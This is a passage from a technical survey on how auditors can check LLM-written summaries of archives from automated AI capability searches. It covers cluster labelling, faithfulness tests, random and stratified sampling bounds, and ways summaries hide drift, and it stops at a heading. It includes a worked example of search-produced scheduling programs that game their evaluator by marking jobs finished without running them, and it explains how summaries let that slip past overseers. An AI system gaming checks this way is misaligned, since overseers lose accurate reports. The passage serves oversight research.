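| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3-8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Replacing the subject with a much weaker model changed the size of the archive by about 5% and left the broad categories similar. The archive more than doubled in size when Claude replaced the original scientist. GPT-4o judged which tasks were new in all three runs, so the increase did not come from Claude applying a looser standard to its own work. However, GPT-4o may have been more likely to judge tasks as new when they were in another model's style.

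Claude's tasks also covered different topics. Nine of the 46 group names contain the word "quantum", and those nine groups hold 633 tasks, or 22% of the archive. The word appears in none of the 25 group names from the run in which GPT-4o invented the tasks. Other groups in Claude's archive cover alien languages, synaesthesia (the blending of senses, such as hearing colours) and the reconstruction of ancient civilisations. GPT-4o was the subject in both runs, so its abilities can't explain the difference. Someone who read only the report on Claude's archive might conclude that GPT-4o is especially good at quantum-inspired design, when the topic is common there because Claude often chose it.

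Lu and colleagues therefore argue for using several scientists together. They also found that three shorter runs of 500 rounds, with GPT-4o in both roles, produced similar maps, which they call a stable "capability signature" of the subject. This suggests that the archive isn't an accident of the random seed. But a scientist with fixed habits would also produce similar maps every time, so stability is poor evidence that the tasks cover what the subject can do. For the same reason, an auditor who notices a sudden change of topics should first check whether somebody upgraded the scientist.

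### Describing entries with a question in mind

When a language model writes a general description of an entry, the user does not control which features it covers. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets developers review large numbers of model-written texts against criteria they write themselves, such as "age appropriateness". For each criterion, the system extracts the relevant passages from every text, labels the function of each passage, and rates it positive or negative. In an explanation of the immune system for a small child, for example, the system labels a sentence about cells firing microscopic guns as personification under "engagement" and as war imagery under "age appropriateness".

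An auditor could apply the same idea to an archive. With the criterion "attempts to influence a person", the charity task would probably get a description that mentions persuasion. The method depends on the list of criteria, though, and omits anything they don't cover. A general description might still mention something nobody thought to ask about, so it makes sense to keep both kinds of description.

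Kim and colleagues tested the extraction step on 402 machine-written passages in which human annotators had marked errors. Their method, which asks for the problem passages first, found 90.2% of the marked sentences, compared with 84.3% for a prompt that asked for a score first and the supporting passages afterwards. With each method, about 39% of the extracted sentences were ones the annotators had not marked.

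The descriptions also depended on the model. Most models Kim and colleagues tried wrote labels tied to the topic of the text, which made it hard to group passages that did the same thing in different contexts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often wrote labels that would fit any topic.

### Statistics, samples or the full data

The next choice is what to tell the model about a cluster. Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues (2026), in *LangLasso*, compared three options. Their tool shows a UMAP map of a data table, the user draws a loop around some of the dots, and GPT-5-mini writes up to 200 words on how the selected rows differ from the rest. The model received one of the following:

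- Summary statistics calculated in advance. For numbers, these include the mean, the range and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. For categories, they include counts.
- The raw data for a random 20% of the selected rows and 20% of the others.
- The raw data for all the rows.

The model wrote the most precise descriptions when it had the statistics. In a table of 11,162 bank customers, everyone in one selected group had a personal loan, and their average balance was about €781, compared with €1,612 for everyone else. With the statistics, the model reported these figures correctly in all three trials. With the 20% sample, it wrote that loans were "very common", left out the balance in one trial, and gave the average of another variable as −1 when it was 0.36.

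With the full data, the descriptions were easier to read but vaguer. Two of the four tables were also too large for the prompt, which makes this option impractical for most archives.

Buchmüller and colleagues did the checking themselves, partly against the statistics they had given the model, so descriptions written from those statistics had some advantage. The wrong average and the missing balance are still errors by any standard. The study included no users, so it can't show which descriptions people understand best.

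Statistics can also hide the structure of a cluster. In a table of 333 penguins, one group on the map contained several species. None of the three versions included this, although the one based on statistics contained the phrase "broad variability". An average over several kinds of entry may describe none of them, so an auditor should also look at how widely the entries vary, or check whether the cluster splits into smaller ones.

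An archive of tasks or programs is mostly text, unlike a table of customers, which already has columns to summarise. Software can still calculate many statistics before the model starts to write, such as success rates, the round in which each entry first appeared, and how often each word occurs. The model then only has to put these numbers into sentences, and the auditor can check the sentences against the numbers.

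### Key terms or titles

For text, the closest equivalent to summary statistics is a list of key terms. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, compared it with a list of titles. They took 15,000 papers from each of four research fields and sorted each set into roughly 100 clusters. The full prompt contained three kinds of information about a cluster:

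- the 12 terms with the highest TF-IDF scores, which are high for terms that are common in the cluster and rare in the others
- the names of its three most frequent journals
- the titles of its three most cited papers, adjusted for field

They then removed parts of the prompt and measured how much the labels changed, using the average cosine similarity between old and new labels over ten runs. Removing the journals made almost no difference. Keeping only the key terms changed the labels moderately, and keeping only the titles changed them most in all four fields. An automatic check also flagged more of the title-only labels as too vague.

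The titles failed because highly cited papers are often not typical of their cluster. One cluster in the cancer field was full of heart-related terms, but none of them appeared in the titles of its most cited papers. A search archive has the same problem. The obvious entries to show the model are the highest-scoring ones, but a program may score highly because it does something the others in its cluster don't.

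The evidence for key terms is suggestive but indirect. No reader compared labels written from key terms with labels written from titles. The automatic check tests whether a label's embedding is closer to a sentence about what distinguishes its own cluster than to the sentences for other clusters. If those sentences consist of key terms, labels written from key terms have an advantage, much as the descriptions based on statistics did in LangLasso.

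Murray and colleagues ran a test with human readers that compared written labels with plain lists of the 12 key terms. A reader saw a cluster's prominent papers and journals and chose its label from four options. The test covered 50 clusters per field.

| Field | Correct with a list of key terms | Correct with a written label |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Cancer research | 90% | 82% |
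| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Applied and developmental psychology | 94% | 82% |

Across all 200 clusters, readers gave 173 correct answers with the lists and 166 with the written labels, a difference that could easily be chance. They said that the lists took longer to use, and that with lists they mostly looked for words that also appeared in the titles, while with written labels they thought about the topic. This favours the written labels, but the readers were members of the research team, and when two of them answered the same 50 questions, they chose the same label only 38 times.

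The test was also fairly easy, because the three wrong options came from randomly chosen clusters. An auditor more often has to distinguish between neighbouring clusters. A label that ignores a cluster's unusual entries would also score just as well, since it would still be the best of the four options.

### Making the labels distinct

A model that names one cluster at a time can't check whether the name also fits a neighboring cluster. LangLasso avoids this by always giving the model information about the entries outside the selection. Murray and colleagues use TF-IDF to remove terms that are common everywhere before the model writes anything, then compare the finished labels with one another. If two clusters have the same label, the model rewrites both. It also rewrites any label that an automatic check finds too vague, using a prompt that quotes the rejected label and asks for a more specific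 one. This process repeats up to ten times. A similar step might have caught the two overlapping puzzle labels in Automated Capability Discovery. Murray and colleagues did not test whether readers prefer the rewritten labels.

Kim and colleagues deal with overlaps at a higher level. Their method, which borrows from Anthropic's Clio system (covered in the next section), first groups similar labels with HDBSCAN, and a model names and describes each group. K-means then sorts these groups into broader ones. Because k-means can split one theme into several parts, a model merges broad groups that seem to cover the same theme. Finally, the model moves each small group to the broad group that fits it best, which corrects cases where two descriptions use similar words for different things. The top level of the report therefore depends on the model's judgment as well as on measured distances, so an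 auditor who wants to reproduce it has to rerun the same model and may get a slightly different result.

Kim and colleagues tested how well their system extracts and scores passages, but not whether the group names are accurate. They chose k-means for the second level because it places every small group in a larger one, but passages that HDBSCAN left out of the small groups never reach the top level. A report built this way should give the number of unassigned passages and a few examples.

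## Testing whether a summary matches the archive

Neither the survey behind Automated Capability Discovery nor the trial of *EVALET* tested a finished summary. Testing one requires comparing it with the entries in the archive. Checking each statement in the summary against the entries tests faithfulness, while checking whether entries from the archive appear in the summary tests completeness. The table lists the main kinds of test.

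| Test | What the tester does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Summarises a collection whose categories the tester already knows | The method can recover categories like these |
| Entailment scoring | Has a model compare a cluster's description with some of its members | The description is true of those members and keeps some of their detail |
| Intruder detection | Hides an outsider among members of a cluster and asks a judge to find it | The members have something in common |
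| Human rating | Shows people a cluster's name next to some of its entries | The name suits those entries |
| Spot check | Draws random entries from one archive and compares them with its summary | How much the summary could have missed in that archive |

### Recovering known categories

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Like the systems in the previous section, it summarises each conversation, groups the summaries with k-means and names the groups. The researchers estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

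Clio's developers tested it on a collection whose contents they knew. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a version of Claude divide each into narrower topics and write several requests per topic. Claude then extended the requests into 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the category they had come from, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language.

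Clio formed and named small clusters on its own, but Tamkin and colleagues then supplied the list of 20 broad categories, and the model only had to match each cluster to one of them. The 94% result therefore shows that the small clusters rarely mixed categories and that their names were clear enough to place them. It doesn't show that Clio would have found the same 20 categories itself, and an auditor with an unfamiliar archive has no such list to supply.

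Clio's accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, the material that a safety reviewer would most want it to sort correctly. Tamkin and colleagues think that Claude's evasiveness lowered the quality of both the analysis and the artificial conversations, and that some categories overlapped.

Rare entries also barely affect overall accuracy. If the first collection had included 40 conversations of some rare kind and Clio had misplaced them all, accuracy would have dropped by 0.2 percentage points. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove a pattern is absent.

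They also checked each stage by hand on real conversations. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate, and the main error was omitting some of the user's requests from summaries of long conversations. Cluster titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from random conversations and 96% of clusters from conversations that safety software had flagged. The inaccurate titles in the flagged set were mostly too generic about the type of harm. On average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. These results are good, but small errors can add up from one stage to the next, so there is reason to test the whole process too.

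An auditor can run a small reconstruction test by planting entries in a copy of the archive. Someone who had no part in the search writes five tasks of a rare kind and adds them to the copy. The auditor generates the report again and checks whether it mentions them, then repeats this with 10, 20 and 40 tasks. The smallest number of tasks that the report reliably mentions is a rough detection threshold for that kind of task.

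### Why artificial data make a summarizer look good

Planted entries may be easier to spot than the ones a search produces. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) shows how wide this gap can be. It presents a system that reports on the mistakes other language models make. For each faulty answer, a model describes the main problem in a sentence or two. The model then groups the descriptions by cumulative clustering, taking them one at a time and either adding each to an error type already in the report or creating a new type.

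To compare the model's groups with a person's, they used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at pairs of items. Suppose one grouping puts A pairs together, the other puts B pairs together, and both put the same T pairs together, out of P pairs in total. Then

ARI = (T − E) ÷ (M − E)

E = A × B ÷ P

M = (A + B) ÷ 2.

E is the average value of T for random groupings with the same group sizes. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

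Suppose a person sorts six tasks into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and a model sorts them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 possible pairs, the person groups 6 together, the model groups 7 together, and both group the same 4 together. E is therefore 2.8, M is 6.5, and the index is 1.2 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.32, although only one task is in the wrong place. If a person sorts 20 items into two groups of ten and the model puts seven of each ten in the matching group, the index is about 0.11.

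The table shows the results for several methods.

| Grouping method | ARI on artificial data | ARI on real data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one description at a time | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, all descriptions in one prompt | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, one description at a time | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, all descriptions in one prompt | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| K-means on embeddings | 0.44 | 0.05 |
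| HDBSCAN on embeddings | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Every method did far worse on real data than on artificial data. Much of the difference comes from how Chirkova and colleagues made the artificial data. They wrote a list of error types and had GPT-4o reword each one many times, so every correct group consisted of paraphrases of the same error type. The real data were 297 faulty answers from 12 data sets, and the groupings started from GPT-4o's descriptions of the errors. About a third of those descriptions did not match the human annotator's explanation.

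Some of the low agreement also reflects different preferences about how to group errors. In a data set of pizza orders, the annotator separated wrong toppings from wrong variables, while the system combined them as "Entity Mislabeling". In school mathematics, 88% of GPT-4o's explanations matched the annotator's, but the ARI was only 0.04. Two people probably wouldn't reach an ARI of 1 on these data either, so the 0.14 is best compared with the agreement between two people. The real data sets are also small, with 9 to 38 answers each, and the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. But a high score on paraphrases is still weak evidence about a real archive.

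When GPT-4o had to group all the artificial descriptions in one prompt, its ARI fell from 1 with 100 items to 0.05 with 1,000, so a test collection should be as large as the archive. GPT-4o also tended to oversimplify unexpected problems. In one case, a question was ambiguous and both the reference answer and the model's answer were valid, but GPT-4o reported only that a required term was missing. A summary of an archive could similarly make an unusual entry sound ordinary.

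### Scoring descriptions for truth and detail

Some tests don't need a correct grouping at all. Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *COMPREHEND*, score each cluster's description against the cluster's own members. An entry entails a description if everything in the description follows from the entry. For an entry x and a description d, a judge (GPT-5.4 Mini) estimates two fractions:

- entailment = details in d that x supports ÷ all details in d
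- informativeness = important details in x that d keeps ÷ all important details in x

The first two scores resemble the faithfulness and completeness fractions in *SAUCE*, applied to one cluster at a time. Both are necessary because a description such as "Solving a problem" would be true of almost any entry and tell the reader almost nothing. A third score, specificity, is the average entailment for the cluster's members minus the entailment for a similar entry outside the cluster.

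The judge scores each description against two randomly chosen members of its cluster, and Balakrishnan and colleagues report the lower score as well as the average. Suppose a cluster contains one task about writing a charity letter to a pensioner and another about selling a warranty by phone. The description "write a letter for a charity" would score 100% on the first task and 0% on the second, so its average entailment would be 50%. The lower score shows that the description fails to cover half the cluster.

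They use these scores to compare their own method with EvalTree, an earlier one. EvalTree repeatedly splits a collection of user requests with k-means, then gives each group a short name. COMPREHEND builds its hierarchy from the bottom up:

1. Pair the requests so that the total similarity between partners is as high as possible.
2. Have a model write a description of each pair that contains only what both requests ask for.
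3. Rewrite the description, up to twice, if its entailment score for either request is below 0.4.
4. Treat the descriptions as new entries and repeat until only one is left.

Because the model describes only two similar texts at a time, it can keep more detail. The table gives the results for 256 real user requests from WildBench. One variant prompts EvalTree for longer names. Another keeps EvalTree's clustering but uses COMPREHEND's prompts and the full text of the requests.

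| | EvalTree | EvalTree, longer names | EvalTree, new prompts and full text | COMPREHEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, lower of two members (%) | 22.6 | 17.6 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| Informativeness, lower of two members (%) | 16.3 | 29.5 | 31.6 | 39.1 |
| Specificity (percentage points) | 13.0 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 32.5 |
| Average length (words) | 5.7 | 19.4 | 21.4 | 21.6 |

Asking for longer names made them more informative but less accurate. About two thirds of the improvement in the first two rows came from the new prompts and the full text. Someone with an existing clustering could therefore get much of the benefit by rewriting its descriptions from the original entries. Even COMPREHEND's 41.7% is low, although the average includes descriptions near the top of the hierarchy, which have to cover dozens of unrelated requests.

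The human check gives less reason for confidence. At least three online workers scored each of 30 COMPREHEND descriptions against two members of the cluster and a similar outsider. Average entailment was 66.4% for the members and 58.9% for the outsider, so the workers rated the descriptions almost as true of an entry outside the cluster. The judge's averages were similar, at 65.7% and 59.8%. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider the judge validated because it agreed with individual workers better than the workers agreed with one another. But the correlation between two workers was only 0.12 for entailment, so exceeding it is weak evidence. With borderline responses removed, the correlation between two workers rose to 0.31, higher than the judge's correlation of 0.21 with individual workers.

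Another experiment tested whether a report lets its reader work out what is in the data. GPT-5.4 Mini used either the EvalTree or the COMPREHEND hierarchy to write a report of about 1,000 words on a model's strengths and weaknesses. The experiment then measured how well the report predicted the model's scores on 64 requests. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.36 with EvalTree and 0.45 with COMPREHEND for Llama-2 7B, and 0.19 and 0.20 for Gemma 7B. With so few requests, these differences could be due to chance, but the design is worth copying. An auditor could give a colleague only the report and ask them to estimate how much of the archive each subject takes up.

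A description can score high on entailment by keeping only what two entries share, which hides from an auditor whatever is unusual about either. If COMPREHEND paired the charity task with an ordinary letter-writing exercise, the description might be "write a letter". That is true of both tasks, so it would score 100% for entailment without mentioning persuasion. Informativeness would fall, but a judge might count persuasion as only one of many omitted details.

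### Finding the intruder

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, used an intruder test on clusters of sentences from book reviews. GPT-4.1 saw four sentences from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers varied how they chose the four sentences and where the intruder came from.

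| Four members chosen from | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the closest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The centre of the cluster | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Anywhere in the cluster | 77.4% | 72.4% |

Where the intruder came from made little difference when the members were central. Choosing members at random lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points, so the clusters had clear centres and less distinct edges. This also matters for the labels, because a smaller version of GPT-4.1 wrote them from the five sentences closest to each centre. An auditor who reads that a clustering passed an intruder test should ask how the testers chose the members. Here, the 72.4% figure is more useful for judging a whole cluster.

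The judge's wrong answers can also reveal clustering errors. One cluster contained sentences that praised books as essential reading and one from a reader who couldn't see why a book was on so many lists. GPT-4.1 picked that sentence instead of the planted intruder. Majer and colleagues count this as a clustering error because the sentence has the opposite sentiment to its neighbours. In an archive, a genuine member that the judge repeatedly picks may also be misplaced.

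A more basic limit of the test is that the judge never sees the cluster's name, so a cluster of persuasion tasks named "Letter writing" could easily pass. One remedy is to show the judge the name, one random member, and four entries from neighbouring clusters, and ask which entry the name describes. The judge should see the original entries, because short descriptions may have lost the detail that matters. Entries that HDBSCAN assigned to no cluster need a separate check, since they would never appear as members.

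### Asking people whether a name fits

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) studied the posts that the social network Bluesky's moderation service labelled as harmful in 2025. The researchers clustered the posts under each label and had a model name the clusters. Three annotators then rated 31 of the names on a scale from 1 to 5, each alongside ten posts from the cluster. The average rating was 4.58, and 92.5% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The annotators agreed fairly well with one another.

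The annotators rated each name on its own, so they could have given a high rating to a name that would suit several clusters equally well. The quiz by Murray and colleagues is a harder test in this respect because readers chose between four labels.

A larger problem can arise when testers sample entries the same way the summarizer's were sampled, because raters cannot notice what both samples missed. The model that named the Bluesky clusters received a sample that favoured posts with a high probability of belonging to the cluster. Suppose a cluster has 200 posts, 20 of them unusual, and each unusual post is a quarter as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one. A sample of ten will then contain no unusual posts about 76% of the time, compared with about 35% if every post has the same chance. If the raters' sample also favours ordinary posts in this way, most raters will see none of the unusual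 ones and will reasonably conclude that the name fits.

### Checking the claims and checking the entries

The same study shows how much the result of a check can depend on whether it starts from the labelled posts or from all posts. Singh and colleagues took 1,000 posts that the moderation service had labelled and 1,000 random posts from the whole network, and judged for themselves which were harmful. They agreed with the service on 83.7% of the labelled posts, which on its own would suggest that the service worked well. But they found 27 harmful posts in the random sample, and the service had labelled only six of them (22.2%). With only 27 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 42%, but even 42% is low.

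An auditor who checks only the statements in a summary could make the same mistake. A spot check of a single archive should therefore have two parts:

1. Divide the summary into separate claims, and have the system attach to each one the numbers of the entries that support it.
2. Open the linked entries and check that they support the claim.
3. Draw a random sample from the whole archive, including unassigned entries. Write a line on each before rereading the summary, so that its wording doesn't influence the notes.
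4. Count the off-theme entries, meaning those that someone who had read only the summary would not expect to find.

How much a link can prove depends on the claim. One linked entry is enough to show that the archive contains at least one persuasion task. The auditor needs a full count or a random sample to check that most tasks in a cluster are about arithmetic, because a few linked examples could come from a small minority. The praise for spatial reasoning in the sample Capability Report would pass a link check, but a random sample of the archive's spatial tasks would show how often the subject failed them. Links can't support a claim that the archive contains no persuasion tasks, because there is no entry to link to.

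Clio has a feature called "traces", which opens representative examples from each cluster. To protect privacy, Tamkin and colleagues restrict it to non-sensitive data and authorised staff. Most archives of programs or tasks don't have this problem, so every reader of the report could open the examples. The feature would be more useful for an audit if it could also open random members of a cluster, because representative examples are the ones most likely to fit the cluster's name.

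The reviewer also needs enough context to judge an entry. Singh and colleagues agreed with the moderation service on 90.9% of the labelled posts that started a conversation, but on only 71.5% of the replies, which they read without seeing the posts that the replies answered. A program may be just as hard to judge without its parent, its test results or the instructions used to produce it.

### How much a random sample can rule out

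If a share p of the archive is off-theme, the chance that n random draws contain no off-theme entry is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 100, this gives 2.95%. A sample of 100 with no off-theme entries is therefore good evidence that such entries make up less than about 3% of the archive, though there may still be some. The limit is approximately 3 ÷ n for a clean sample, and higher if the sample contains an off-theme entry.

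| Entries read | Upper limit if none is off-theme | Upper limit if one is off-theme |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The formula assumes a very large archive. In a small one, a sample of 100 entries is a sizeable share, so the limit is slightly lower. After a clean sample of 100, the imaginary archive of 400 tasks could have up to ten off-theme tasks, and an archive of 1,330 could have about 37.

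The limit also assumes that the reviewer recognises every off-theme entry. If the reviewer notices only 80% of them, the upper limit rises from 3% to about 3.7%. If no reader can recognise a certain kind of off-theme entry, such as a program that looks like an ordinary efficiency improvement, the calculation puts no upper limit on how common that kind is.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single dangerous entry. The chance that a sample includes it equals the share of the archive sampled, so a sample of 100 from 1,330 has a 7.5% chance. An auditor worried about such an entry should also read the unassigned entries and those with no close relatives in the family tree.

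A reviewer who has found one off-theme entry can look for more among its nearest neighbours. Singh and colleagues took 336 posts with automatic labels and found the most similar unlabelled post to each. Of these similar posts, 36 (10.7%) were harmful posts that the service had missed, compared with 21 (2.1%) of the 1,000 random posts. The comparison is rough because the two groups covered different kinds of post. A search near known off-theme entries also can't show how common such entries are in the whole archive, so a reviewer still needs a random sample to estimate that.

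### Sampling by cluster, lineage and time

A simple random sample can miss small clusters. In the 400-task archive, a sample of 40 would include no tasks from a cluster of eight about 43% of the time. If the archive has 20 clusters, drawing two tasks from each takes the same amount of reading and includes every cluster. This is called stratified sampling, and the clusters are the strata.

Entries from small strata then have a higher chance of selection, so the auditor has to correct for this when estimating a share for the whole archive. If stratum h has Nₕ of the archive's N entries, and xₕ of the nₕ entries drawn from it are off-theme, then

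estimated share = Σₕ (Nₕ ÷ N) × (xₕ ÷ nₕ).

The correction can be large. Singh and colleagues drew about 111 posts for each of nine labels. They agreed with the service on every post labelled as pornography but on only 51% of those labelled as rude. Their overall agreement rate of 83.7% gives the nine labels nearly equal weight. Pornography accounts for about seven in ten of the service's labels, so weighting each label by how often it occurs raises the rate to about 95%, which describes the average labelled post rather than the average label.

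Sampling by cluster can miss errors in a summary that uses the same clusters. If the embedding puts the charity task among the letters, the task is also in the letter-writing stratum, and two draws from a large stratum will probably miss it. Sampling by time or lineage doesn't depend on the embedding or on what a model wrote about an entry, because both come from the search's own records.

To sample by time, the auditor can divide the archive into quarters by arrival date and read the same number of entries from each. In the imaginary archive, where persuasion grew from one of the first hundred tasks to thirty of the last hundred, a sample of 25 from each quarter would probably include none from the first quarter and seven or eight persuasion tasks from the last.

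To sample by lineage, the auditor draws from each major branch of the family tree. Suppose a search has kept 990 programs, 900 from one branch and ten from each of nine others. A random sample of 100 would include about 91 from the large branch and roughly one from each small one. Drawing ten from every branch also takes 100 readings and covers the small branches completely. However, the auditor learns less about the large branch, where a clean sample of ten still leaves an upper limit of about 26%.

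Using all three criteria at once would create too many strata. Twenty clusters, four quarters and ten branches make 800 combinations, many of them empty. An auditor with time for 100 entries could instead draw 40 at random from the whole archive and divide the other 60 among clusters, quarters and branches. If the 40 random entries are clean, they alone give an upper limit of 7.2%. The other 60 are more likely to include something rare.

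None of these samples includes candidates the search rejected. If the full log still exists, an auditor can sample those candidates and calculate a separate limit for them.

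## How a plausible summary can hide drift

A summary can be accurate each time it appears and still hide a change. Suppose a search looks for programs that order jobs well on a shared computer. The evaluator simulates a day's jobs and scores each program by how early it marks them as finished. In the first report, a cluster of 200 programs is named "Scheduling heuristics". Ten of them score highly by marking jobs as finished without running them. The search then produces more programs that use this trick, and they replace lower-scoring programs that do run the jobs. By the second report, 80 of the cluster's 200 programs use the trick. Both reports show the same name and the same number of programs, and the name still fits the other 120 and arguably the 80 as well, since they also put jobs in some order.

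The table lists six ways a report can hide such a change and how good the evidence is for each. Most of the evidence comes from other collections of text, such as customer questions and news articles, so applying it to search archives is an inference.

| Route | What the reader sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | The same name on a cluster whose contents have changed | Demonstrated for single summaries, inferred for change over time |
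| Small samples | No mention of a rare kind of entry | Follows from probability |
| Rebuilt categories | Different names and counts in every report | Unstable clusters demonstrated, hidden drift inferred |
| Residual categories | A steady share of "Other" | Inferred |
| One model in several roles | A proposer, judge and summarizer that agree | Shared errors demonstrated in other tasks, hidden drift inferred |
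| Rolling summaries | Reports that gradually lose earlier findings | Loss demonstrated for other texts, hidden drift inferred |

### Majority labels

A cluster's name has to describe the whole cluster, so models tend to name what most of its members share. Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering*, documents this problem for k-LLMmeans, a version of k-means. Most rounds work as in ordinary k-means, but at set intervals a language model writes a short summary of each cluster, and the embedding of that summary becomes the new centre.

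One example cluster contains two questions about booking train tickets and one about canceling a ticket for a refund, but its summary is "Questions about booking train tickets." Diaz-Rodriguez calls this "minority-topic overshadowing" and considers it inherent in any method that represents a cluster by a single summary or average. In another example, questions about blocking lost and stolen cards became "Questions about using the banking service", a name so general that it would still fit after almost any change to the cluster. These examples come with no figures for how often such failures occur.

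*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured a similar effect. Language models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. A scoring model trained on human ratings then rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Scores were lower for people who believed their view differed from most Americans', by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers divided the opinions at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. A gap of 0.08 is small in absolute terms, but it is about as large as the 0.07 difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models in the study's main comparison. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

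Diaz-Rodriguez suggests one remedy, letting the summary list a few subtopics, as in "booking and cancelling train tickets". To show drift, the list also needs counts, such as "120 programs order jobs, and 80 mark jobs as finished without running them". Software should calculate these counts before the model writes the summary.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate the two steps in this way for film reviews. A model first extracts each critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A formula then finds the overall set of verdicts ω that differs least from the individual reviews K₁ to Kₙ, by minimising

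D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ)),

where d measures the disagreement with one review and f combines the results. Only then does a model turn the verdicts into prose. With this method, weaker models handled disagreement about as well as stronger ones. Some strong models, including GPT-5, also did reasonably well without it.

An auditor should copy the extraction step but keep the counts of each verdict instead of merging them. If f adds up the disagreements and each verdict is yes or no, merging gives the majority verdict on each aspect, which would again hide the 80 programs. Even with the counts, someone has to think to ask whether each program runs its jobs.

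### Small samples

The model that summarizes a cluster often reads only some of the entries, so it can miss a rare kind of entry, just as a human spot check can. If a share p of the cluster is off-theme and the model reads m entries chosen at random, the probability that it sees no off-theme entries is again (1 − p)ᵐ. For the ten programs in the first report, p is 5%, so a model that reads 20 entries misses all ten programs 36% of the time. One version of k-LLMmeans reads only ten entries per cluster, which raises that probability to 60%.

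| Off-theme share | 10 entries read | 20 entries read | 50 entries read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The last row shows that a small sample is unlikely to hide the 80 programs in the second report. Small samples mainly hide the start of a change, when it would be easiest to correct. They can also produce false alarms. Suppose the off-theme share stays at 5% and the model mentions every kind of entry in its sample of 20. For 46% of pairs of successive reports, one will mention off-theme programs and the other won't. A reader who has seen several such false alarms may ignore a real change.

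A model may also leave out an unusual entry that was in its input. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which presents a method for finding what fine-tuning has changed in a language model, had GPT-5.1 describe sets of ten transcripts in at most ten words. Only patterns present in all ten were likely to appear in the description, which the paper counts as an advantage because it removes noise. A summarizer that applied that rule to ten random programs from the second report would mention the trick only if all ten used it, and the chance of that is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The trick would have to spread to 187 of the 200 programs before the summary was more likely than not to mention it. The transcripts in *Watch the Weights* were extreme cases rather than a random sample, so the calculation only illustrates how strict such a rule can be.

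Larger samples help, but models don't necessarily make good use of a longer input. In the study of public opinions, the summaries' scores improved until the input reached about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

Another option is to choose entries that are far apart in the embedding space. Diaz-Rodriguez compared this with choosing entries at random, from the centre of a cluster, or from its edge. Clustering accuracy differed by less than three percentage points on each data set, and no method was consistently best. But overall accuracy hardly changes when a rare subtopic goes missing, so this comparison can't show which method finds rare entries most reliably. Testing every entry for a known risk is safer, for example by checking whether each program really ran the jobs.

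### Categories rebuilt for each report

Suppose the software clusters the archive from scratch before the second report. Instead of "Scheduling heuristics", the reader sees "Greedy ordering" with 90 programs, "Load balancing" with 70 and "Fast completion" with 40. The 80 programs that use the trick are spread over all three. No category appears in both reports, so the reader can't subtract the old counts from the new ones. The new names might come from a change in the search, a different random seed or the model's choice of words.

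Clusters can vary from run to run even when the data stay the same. Diaz-Rodriguez ran ordinary k-means ten times on a set of requests to a voice assistant, giving it the correct number of clusters. Accuracy averaged 59.4%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. It is fairly safe to infer that such variation would hide drift from a reader.

A simple remedy is to start each clustering from the previous one. The version of k-LLMmeans for incoming text does this, then updates each centre by the rule

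new centre = (1 − η) × old centre + η × centre of the new batch

η = number of new entries ÷ (number of old entries + number of new entries).

The categories then continue from one report to the next, but they can drift with the search. If a category with 200 entries receives 200 more, its centre moves halfway towards the centre of the new batch. After several such batches, a familiar category may contain kinds of entries that overseers never approved.

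Software can also sort the entries from both dates into both sets of categories and show the results in a cross-table. In the scheduling example, the table would show that all three new clusters belong to the old "Scheduling heuristics" category. The reader could then ignore the apparent change of subject, but would still need another check to find the trick.

### Residual categories

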